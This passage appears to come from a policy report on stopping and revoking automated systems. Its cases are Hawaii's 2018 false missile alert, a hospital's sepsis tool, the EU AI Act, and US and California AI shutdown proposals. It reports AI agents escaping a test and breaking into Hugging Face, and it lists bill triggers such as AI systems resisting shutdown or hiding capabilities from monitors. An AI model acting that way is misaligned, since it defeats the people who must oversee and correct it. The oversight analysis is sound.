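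DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the first report. It introduced annual training on the use of discretion and promised a protocol with Services Australia for checking how new laws affect automated systems. It also promised new consultation on digital protections for job seekers that Parliament had required in 2022 but the Secretary had still not issued. The recommendations call for quick action on errors, but none specifies how serious a legal doubt must be to require a pause, or how long DEWR may study the doubt while the penalties continue.

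The condition for restarting cancellations is much stricter than the earlier condition for continuing them. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), published on 6 August, the Secretary said she would not resume reductions or cancellations until someone could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law. Before the pause, cancellations continued until lawyers gave her reason to think they were unlawful.

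All four pauses were in force in August 2025, and the first was still in force in December. The government's mid-year budget update that month included $44 million to fix known problems in the framework. The Point (2026), a news site, reported that most of the money would go towards human decision-makers who would consider people's individual circumstances.

New software will also need careful testing before a restart. In 2023, DEWR corrected two older faults that had together kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone too long. The corrections created another fault, which imposed 99 wrongful penalties on 73 people before DEWR fixed it in April 2024.

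## Taking back an approval: Hawaii's false missile alert and a hospital's sepsis alarm

Australia's pause on benefit cancellations prevented new penalties but did not help people whose payments had already ended. Organisations face the same problem when they withdraw an approval, because its effects may continue.

Revocation can mean withdrawing either a single action already taken, such as a payment, a letter or a public warning, or a standing approval, such as a payee's place on a bank customer's trusted list. Officials in Hawaii had to withdraw a single action in January 2018, after they sent the whole state a false warning of a missile attack. A University of Michigan hospital withdrew a standing approval in April 2020, when it switched off a tool that alerted nurses to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

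### Thirty-eight minutes

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency was practising its response to a ballistic missile. A night-shift supervisor phoned the incoming day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later said he had heard only that sentence and believed the threat was real. He selected the live alert from a menu that also contained the test alerts, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

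The warning went to phones, televisions and radios in a state with about 1.4 million residents. Wiley (2018) reconstructed the morning for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. The table follows his account, except for the entries on the county hotline and the news app, which come from the state's own investigation, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018). Some times in the two accounts differ by a minute.

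| Time | Event | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert | 0 |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, and the watch centre realises that the alert is public | 1 |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. Staff tell the counties over a hotline | 2 |
| 8:10 | The director and Pacific Command confirm that there is no missile | 3 |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert | 5 |
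| 8:13 | Staff begin contacting county agencies and broadcasters | 6 |
| 8:19 | The Hawaii News Now app sends its users a correction | 12 |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter | 13 |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts it | 17 |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to decide how to send a correction through the alert systems | 20 |
| 8:30 | They reach the federal disaster agency, FEMA, for advice | 23 |
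| 8:31 | A deputy chief logs in and starts to write the correction | 24 |
| 8:45 | The correction goes to phones, televisions and radios | 38 |

Staff needed almost no time to discover the mistake. They were telling callers that the alert was false by 8:08, and three minutes after sending it they had confirmation from the military. The remaining time divides into four stretches:

- 5 minutes until someone cancelled the alert
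- 15 minutes until staff met to choose a way of correcting it
- 4 minutes to choose the type of message and consult FEMA
- 14 minutes to write and send it

### What the cancellation did

In the American alert systems, the "cancel" command instructs equipment but shows the public nothing, though someone in a hurry may mistake it for the whole remedy. CSRIC VII, a council that advises the FCC, set out the effects of each command in its *Report on Standard Operating Procedures for Emergency Alerting Communications* (2020), two years after the Hawaii alert.

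| Command | Effect on phones | Effect on television and radio |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The broadcast stops. The phone shows nothing new | None, if the station has already broadcast the alert |
| Update | The old broadcast stops and a new message appears | Stations receive a new alert |

Phone networks repeat an alert until it expires or someone cancels it, so that it reaches people who had no signal or have just entered the area. Hawaii's cancellation therefore kept the alert from reaching people whose phones were off at 8:07, such as passengers on a flight. People who had already received it still had the message on their screens: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

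The television and radio version also included the sentence "We will announce when the threat has ended." The alert systems carried no such announcement for 33 minutes after the cancellation, so listeners who trusted the message had good reason to believe the danger continued and to stay under cover.

### Wording, permission and channel

The agency had a 20-step checklist for a missile attack and had practised it 26 times. According to Oliveira, the checklist had no steps for responding to a false alert. Its last three steps, for deactivation, applied if the military decided that the missile would miss or if the expected time of impact passed, but they did not include a message to the public. The drill on 13 January was to end after step 7, before any of these.

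Planners elsewhere in the agency had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the agency would have avoided the delay if it had written that procedure in the preceding two months.

Staff therefore had to compose the correction during the emergency. They first picked an event code, the label that tells broadcasters' equipment what kind of alert it is handling. The false alert had gone out as a Civil Danger Warning, and staff thought it inadvisable to send another, so they chose a Civil Emergency Message instead. A deputy chief then built the message remotely, and the text that reached phones was 15 words long.

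Accounts conflict on whether staff thought they needed permission. Oliveira found that the agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA, which runs the system that passes state alerts to phone networks and broadcasters. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) reports that staff later told federal inspectors they knew they could act alone but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. It also quotes a deputy chief at the state agency, who first wrote that he sent the correction "after getting authorization". FEMA asked him to change this to say that it had given guidance. His first wording suggests that at least one senior person thought of the call as a request for permission.

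The call itself caused little delay. Staff first tried FEMA at 8:26, got no answer, and reached someone at 8:30 who agreed with their choice within 45 seconds. But if they put off the correction because they thought they lacked the authority to send it, that misunderstanding may also explain part of the 15 minutes before they met.

The agency also had trouble getting the correction to the public. Its social media posts appeared 25 minutes before the official correction, but its Twitter message went directly only to the account's followers. The governor said he could not repost it sooner because he did not know his Twitter password. Calls from the public congested the agency's telephone lines. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), the review that the governor then ordered, found that the missile checklist had no step for notifying the agency's public information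 officer, which delayed word to the media.

One channel, the hotline to the counties, worked well. Two minutes after the alert, an employee used it to announce that there was no missile, then called the roll so that each county could acknowledge the message. The hotline already existed, its users were known, and nobody had to approve the wording.

Rushing a correction is risky because the correction can also be wrong. If a missile had been on its way and an officer had sent a false all-clear, people would have left shelter just before the impact. An agency should confirm a correction with the source of the original warning before sending it. In Hawaii, this confirmation took until 8:10. If a message had been ready and someone had been authorised to send it, the public could have had the correction a minute or two later.

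### The reforms

The agency added an "all clear" option to its menu and wrote deactivation procedures by 24 January, eleven days after the alert. It prepared a template for correcting false alerts and decided that two officers must validate every alert and test. The two-officer rule would probably have stopped the false alert, because only the officer at the terminal believed the missile was real. The rule could also delay a correction if the second officer is busy, so it works best when the correction is already written and the second officer only has to read it.

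The FCC's *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* followed in April 2018. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, its recommendations include sending corrections over the same systems as the false alert, having a procedure for notifying the media, and setting up backup lines of communication in case the telephones jam.

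A correction sent through the same system as the false alert may still not reach the same people. Broadcasters set their equipment to forward only some types of alert automatically. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that a minority of stations did not relay the missile warning because they had not set their equipment to forward it. CSRIC VII concluded that a correction on television and radio must carry the same event code as the false alert, so that the same stations relay it. By that standard, Hawaii made a mistake when it changed the code, though an understandable one, since a new "danger warning" might have alarmed people before they read it. CSRIC VII also suggested sending corrections to phones over a slightly larger area than the original alert, because some recipients will have driven away.

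For phone alerts, the council recommended cancelling the alert immediately, then sending a new message as soon as possible. It preferred an update that an officer could send with a single touch, which would stop the old alert and tell recipients it was cancelled. Some alerting agencies had this function in 2020, but it was not widespread.

Some other agencies had fewer tools than Hawaii for taking back an alert. Monterey Park, California, once sent a live alert when it meant to send a test, and its software had no cancel function. FEMA had only recommended that suppliers include one, but after the inspectors' report it agreed to write such functions into its agreements with the authorities that send alerts.

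### The sepsis tool

A sepsis tool needs a different kind of revocation because the problem is the approval of the tool, not any one alert. The University of Michigan's hospital adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program from Epic Systems that estimates from patients' records who may be developing sepsis. Once in service, the program could interrupt nurses whenever its scores triggered an alert.

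In spring 2020, nurses reported that the sepsis alarm was alerting too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital stopped the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first patient with COVID-19. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a feverish patient was much more likely than before to have something other than bacterial sepsis.

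The software had not changed, but an assumption behind its approval had stopped being true. The same thing happened with Australia's benefits software when Parliament amended the law.

Wong and colleagues counted at most one alert per patient per day at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The figures are average daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
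|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Some of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and so had fewer of their healthier patients. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of about 14%. The actual share was 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43% even though there were fewer patients. Either the remaining patients were much sicker than before or the tool was wrongly flagging them.

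The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but give no error rate, and the two papers share an author at Michigan, so they are not independent. The committee may have been right either way. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections.

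### When to withdraw a standing approval

Frequent false alarms are a poor trigger, because a sepsis tool produces many on an ordinary day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined nearly 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model gave about six false alerts for every true one and still missed 38% of sepsis cases. A nurse who complains of false alarms is probably right, but the complaint alone does not show that anything has changed.

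A departure from the tool's own normal level is more informative. Suppose the hospitals had agreed to review the tool whenever the share of patients with an alert reached 13.5%, one and a half times its usual 9%. On the combined figures, the share would have crossed that line in the third week of the pandemic, about a week before Michigan switched off its alerts. A real increase in sepsis would also trigger the rule, so it should start a review and leave the decision to people who can examine the cases.

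Finlayson and colleagues also suggest watching for the causes. Their checklist includes new equipment, new record-keeping software, different patients, new treatments and a new disease. They want clinicians to have an easy way to report concerns, and the committee to tell them what it did in response. When a hospital approves a tool, it could write down the relevant assumptions and treat it as a reason to reconsider if any of them fails.

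Switching off a sepsis alarm may also do harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. The studies covered many different systems in emergency departments, and hospitals that install alerts may improve sepsis care in other ways at the same time. Wong and colleagues had earlier judged that such systems had not reliably improved outcomes. Because the evidence is unsettled, a committee cannot assume that switching off an alarm makes patients safer.

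What replaces the tool therefore matters, but neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report what Michigan's clinicians used instead. One possible fallback was the older method of applying simple clinical rules to signs such as temperature and heart rate, though COVID-19 would have made fever less useful for those rules too.

The two papers also describe the decision differently. Wong and colleagues write that the hospital "paused" the alerts, while Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the tool. In a playbook these would be separate orders. Whoever holds restart authority can lift a pause, but a tool that has lost its approval should go through approval again. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently before it enters a new clinical setting, so that staff can compare its scores with patient outcomes before anyone acts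 on the scores. The same test would suit a tool returning after its approval was revoked.

Michigan made its decision more than six years ago, in the first weeks of a pandemic. The decision shows that a hospital committee could withdraw a tool within weeks, but it doesn't show how hospitals govern such decisions in 2025 and 2026.

### What the procedure must contain

The two cases suggest that an organisation should prepare four things before it needs to revoke an approval. The most laborious is a list of everything the approval set in motion. For the missile alert, this would have included the phones that had received the message, the phones that had not, the broadcasters, the counties, the police and the people in shelters. Cancelling the alert only stopped it from reaching more phones. For a sepsis tool, the list might include patients who are on antibiotics because of that morning's alerts,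 nurses assigned to answer the alerts, and other software that uses the scores. Somebody has to decide whether to stop each entry, reverse it or let it finish. An organisation that withdraws an AI agent's access needs a similar list of the jobs the agent has already started.

It also needs a prepared correction that tells recipients what was wrong and what to do now. People sheltering from a missile need to hear that they can come out. On a hospital ward, nurses who have worked with sepsis alerts for months may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, but once the tool is off, that absence means nothing. Disabling the alerts without telling the wards could cause the error of omission that automation bias makes likely, so the notice should say plainly that the tool is off and which checks replace it.

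A named sender must have the authority to issue the correction, the password needed to send it, and a deputy. The sender should not be the person who made the mistake. When a colleague told the officer in Hawaii to cancel the alert, he did not respond, and another employee took over his mouse. The authority should be in writing, so that nobody spends the first minutes wondering whether to ask another agency. Where a committee decides, as at Michigan, someone must be able to pause the tool until the committee meets.

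Finally, someone has to check that recipients have acted. Hawaii did this for the counties within minutes by roll call. A roll call isn't possible for a whole state, but staff can check their own phones, which is how they discovered the false alert, and watch the main television stations. A hospital can ask each ward to acknowledge the notice and then count the alerts that still appear. If 22 of 24 wards reply, the coordinator can telephone the other two.

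## What AI law requires, and what it leaves to the organisation

Hawaii's emergency agency and the Michigan hospital had to work out for themselves how to take back an approval. AI law will soon give such organisations limited help. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to include a way to stop them, and requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to competent people. It mostly leaves those organisations to decide when to stop a system, how quickly, what happens if nobody answers and who may switch it back on. In the United States, several proposals from 2026 would require a way to shut down the most powerful AI models, and some would let a government order the shutdown. None had become law as of late November.

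### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who receives public benefits. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Human oversight has its own article. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows that the provider must enable reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three are matters of understanding: reviewers must be able to monitor the system and know its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. The other two give them control:

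- Under paragraph 4(d), a reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Under paragraph 4(e), a reviewer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter uses the first power when she puts a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist, and the second, a pause, when she halts the ranking of all applicants.

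Article 14 does not define a safe state. For software that ranks job applicants, it may be enough to stop and keep the applications. For a car or a ventilator, the provider has to work out who could be hurt when the machine stops, as the Cruise collision showed. The provider may build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A "similar procedure" could therefore be an instruction in the manual for the deployer's staff to disconnect the system from the database. Before buying, a deployer should find out whether the stop is built in or has to be carried out by its own staff.

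Three other articles also deal with stopping. The table describes them as the EU adopted them in 2024.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(d) | Provider | Enable reviewers to disregard, override or reverse an output |
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Enable reviewers to halt the system in a safe state |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system resilient to faults, possibly through backups or fail-safe plans |
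| 20 | Provider | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if there is reason to think it breaches the Act |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |

Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve resilience, so a provider could meet the requirement by other means. Article 20 is stricter, but it applies only when a system breaches the Act. A system can meet every requirement and still start making bad decisions after its surroundings change, as the sepsis tool probably did in 2020.

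Article 26 is the most important part of the Act for a reviewer's employer. Poland's employment offices would have struggled to meet its requirement that reviewers have authority, because some managers forbade overrides. The article also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, even without proof of harm. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a pause. Under a similar rule, Australia's employment department would have found it hard to keep cancelling benefits for 297 days after its lawyers raised their doubt.

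However, the Act would probably not have covered that department's software even in Europe. Its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people, which is what the Australian system appears to have done. The Act also exempts fraud detection from the high-risk category that covers credit scoring, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not apply to the bank's fraud model in the first section either.

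The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Providers that follow an officially recognised standard can presume that they meet the matching requirements of the Act. But a standard for providers is unlikely to specify which of a deployer's employees may order a pause outside working hours.

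### Four questions without an answer

Even a deployer that meets all these duties still has to settle four points:

- **The trigger.** Article 14 gives the reviewer the ability to stop a system but no sign that obliges her to. Article 26 gives the organisation a legal test that staff would have to translate into something they can observe, such as a rejection rate.
- **The time allowed.** Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately, but neither it nor the other articles set a limit in seconds or hours. The European trading rules require an alert within five seconds.
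- **The default.** With one exception, the articles do not determine what the system does while it waits for a reviewer who does not answer.
- **The restart.** None of the articles names a role that may end a pause, or sets a condition for ending it.

Suppose an employer's ranking system automatically rejects 40 applicants an hour. At 5 p.m. on Friday, a recruiter notices that it is rejecting nearly everyone who has taken parental leave. The stop button works and she has been trained, but her employer allows her to change only individual results. The manager who is authorised to halt the whole system returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. By then, the system has sent another 2,560 rejections.

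The provider has met its obligations. The employer may have breached Article 26, because it now has reason to suspend the system, but it could argue that a recruiter's suspicion on a Friday evening does not yet count as the organisation's own. It could avoid this argument by adding a sentence to its playbook that lets any trained recruiter hold all rejections until the next working day, which would delay them by a weekend if her suspicion were wrong.

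The exception on defaults concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), the default is inaction: the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras identify a spectator as someone on a banned list and the second reviewer is away, the stewards may not remove him on the basis of that identification. The rule need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though a mistaken identification in those fields can harm a person far more than removal from a stadium.

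There is good reason to leave the other questions open, because the Act covers systems with very different decision windows. A single time limit would be useless for some and impossible to meet for others. Article 14 therefore requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. However, an organisation can leave the questions unanswered and discover the gap during an incident.

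Article 27 reduces this risk for public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if the risks they identified occur. A deployer could meet this duty with a vague paragraph or by writing a proper playbook.

### Three shorter instruments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and sorts their systems into four levels by impact. For the two highest levels, a department must have a contingency plan or backup system in case the automated one is unavailable. The European articles only suggest such a fallback. But the Canadian wording fits a system that has crashed better than one that is running and making wrong decisions, such as Knight Capital's router, which was available throughout the 45 minutes in which it lost the company's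 money.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to give "high-impact" AI a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, where practicable. Agencies must also stop using such AI if it does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. As with Article 20, a breach of the rules triggers the duty to stop, and harm alone does not. If a system meets the minimum practices but malfunctions, the agency would have to rely on the fail-safe, and the agency decides what that fail-safe does.

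The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to pause authority. In Manage 2.4, it recommends having mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends assigning responsibility for doing so and making sure that the people concerned understand it. Because the trigger is the system's behaviour, staff would not have to establish a legal breach first. The framework is voluntary, though, and an organisation still has to decide how large an inconsistency justifies deactivation.

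Following all three instruments would give an organisation a better start on a playbook than following just one, but the organisation would still need to add time limits and a rule for restarting.

### Who could order a stop in the United States

The American proposals cover the most powerful general AI models, whereas the European duties mainly cover ranking and scoring systems. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Legislators responded with several "kill switch" plans, which differ on who would control the switch.

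| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House of Representatives) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and in committee at the end of August |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The developer | Failed to get fast-track approval on 16 September |
| California's executive order of 18 September | Nobody yet, because it only requested recommendations | Recommendations published in November |
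| California's recommendations | State officials | Not binding; legislators can introduce bills from 7 December |

The status of the House bill comes from PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill-tracking page. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate bill leaves the decision with the companies. Its sponsor, the Republican senator John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent to advance it, a procedure that a single senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), fellow Republican Rand Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. The bill could still pass by an ordinary vote, but the day before the objection, Stanciuc (2026),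 in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of its three AI bills.

Two more federal proposals were at an early stage in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, reports that three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for state AI laws and penalise near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused harm but did not.

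### How the House bill would work

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 US House bill written by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would cover any company that offers others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down.

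The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would count, provided they happened outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
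- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The two numbers in the second item make it a clear trigger, but officials would know the figures only after the harm had occurred. The last item, by contrast, is triggered too easily. Read literally, it covers a customer-service program that has learned to end conversations early because short calls score well. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over something so minor.

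It is also doubtful whether the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. The breach began during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that it happened within structured testing, though the Secretary could have answered that breaking into another company is not part of any test. The revenue condition may also have excluded the model that escaped. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies it as pre-release, and a model that nobody can buy would have had no revenue in the previous year. The Secretary could close this gap by rule, since the bill would require annual updates to the definitions of the systems and companies it covers.

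Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order on the company's own servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. Australia's employment department would have benefited from such a check on its second pause.

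The bill's weak point is speed, because a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary learned of the incident only from that report, 15 days could pass before the government began to review it. California's vehicle regulator had a similar difficulty with Cruise in 2023. With such a delay, the timing condition from the first section would hold only for harms that develop over weeks, unless the company stopped the system itself or officials learned of the incident some other way.

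A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. If its system earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, a company ordered to shut it down completely would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The government would then have to rely on a lawsuit by the Attorney General or on the company's concern for its reputation.

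Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that discovered during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism was broken could therefore avoid a penalty for the defect by repairing it within that period. The bill requires companies to maintain the mechanism but does not explicitly require them to test it before an incident.

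### The missing restart

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider it, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the bill would treat silence as a refusal. This is a conservative default, but a mistaken order could keep a model offline for a week before the company had any reply. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

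The bill does not say how an order ends. If the company corrects the fault on the tenth day, the 48 hours for a petition have already passed, and the court procedure is designed to review the original order, not the repair. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill sets no conditions for doing so and no date for reviewing it. A reactor operator, by contrast, knows from the specifications which equipment must work before the plant can start.

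California's recommendations handle this better. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, the state would rescind its order once the imminent danger had passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance. Someone would still have to decide when the danger had passed, and the legislature could specify in the bill who that is.

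### California's second attempt

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required an AI kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His executive order of 18 September 2026 did not require one either, but it directed state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

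The order did, however, address verification, which the House bill neglects. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order asked for proposals under which an independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked. The experts who advised on the report also recommended that developers demonstrate that they can shut models down. If the law required timed demonstrations, regulators would learn the stop latency before an emergency.

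Such checks depend on the auditors' independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a developer could not choose its own. They also wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would make a state order more likely to arrive in time.

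The proposed trigger is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. Bureau of AI objects that such standards require judgement rather than measurement. That is true, and the official applying them will be under great pressure. But a purely numerical trigger would miss any danger its drafters had not foreseen. California could combine the two, as nuclear plants do, by listing a few events that always require a stop, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and leaving other cases to judgement.

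Under the recommendations, the developer would normally act first. CalMatters describes the state's power as one it would use when a developer refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. This order makes sense because the developer's engineers will usually see the problem before any official does. The developer therefore needs to settle its own pause authority in advance, whatever the legislature decides.

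### Services that depend on the model

Supporters of the House bill argue that no law currently guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. A statement published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu also argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and sell them for more important work. In his office's repost of *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu called it "imperative" that federal officials have clear authority to shut down rogue models.

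The main practical objection is that other organisations rely on these models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a shutdown would raise concerns about business continuity. Paul similarly asked whether Kennedy's bill would require doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill would not require this of a hospital, but the hospital's prescription software would stop working if it ran on a model that the government had shut down.

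The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* goes further, claiming in its title that a mandated switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. For example, an attacker could take control of the switch and use it to disable every hospital and power company that depends on the model. The risk is real, but it is a reason to protect the switch carefully. A large developer can already cut off its customers without such a law, so an attacker who got deep enough into its systems could do so today.

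The objection about continuity deserves more weight, and under the cost rule, much depends on the alternatives to a full shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-day shutdown would cost a model's customers $300 million and would prevent all of the $10 billion in damage that the model would cause if uncontrolled.

| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Worth ordering if the chance of disaster exceeds |
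|---|---|---|
| Shut down the model, customers unprepared | $300 million | 2.9% |
| Shut down the model, customers have a fallback | $60 million | 0.6% |
| Disable only the dangerous capability | $20 million | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that disabling one capability removes the danger completely, which officials may not know in the first hours. Even so, officials with a narrow option, or with well-prepared customers, could act on much weaker evidence. The House bill takes some account of this, as it would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and intermediate steps such as slowing the model, disabling a capability, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is not always safe, as Knight's technicians discovered when they restored their old code.

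The emergency power is less carefully drafted. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but does not mention the harm that stopping the system would do to others. California's recommendation that officials use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat would be a better test, although it also considers only what the threat requires. If only a full shutdown would remove the threat, officials would still need to weigh the effect on a hospital that relies on the system.

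Organisations that build services on someone else's model cannot leave shutdown planning to the developer or the government. Under the House bill, they would hear of an order only after the Secretary had issued it, and only "to the extent practicable". Bureau of AI sensibly advises them to record how they would disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working. They also need to plan for a shutdown they did not choose. An insurer might use a model to process 1,500 claims a day and have staff who can handle 200 by hand. If the model were offline for the seven days that a request for reconsideration could take, 9,100 claims would be waiting at the end of that period. The insurer should decide now which 200 to handle first each day, and claims for urgent medical treatment could reasonably come first.

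## AI agents: approving, stopping and restarting them

The American shutdown bills concern whole models and rare emergencies, but an organisation that uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, has to decide about single actions, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The usual safeguard is an approval step, in which the software holds a risky action until a person allows it. This step can only stop actions that pass through it. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents had carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

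### From proposal to action

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result and plans again. A surrounding program called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A chatbot can only tell a customer how to get a refund, but an agent connected to the payment system can send one.

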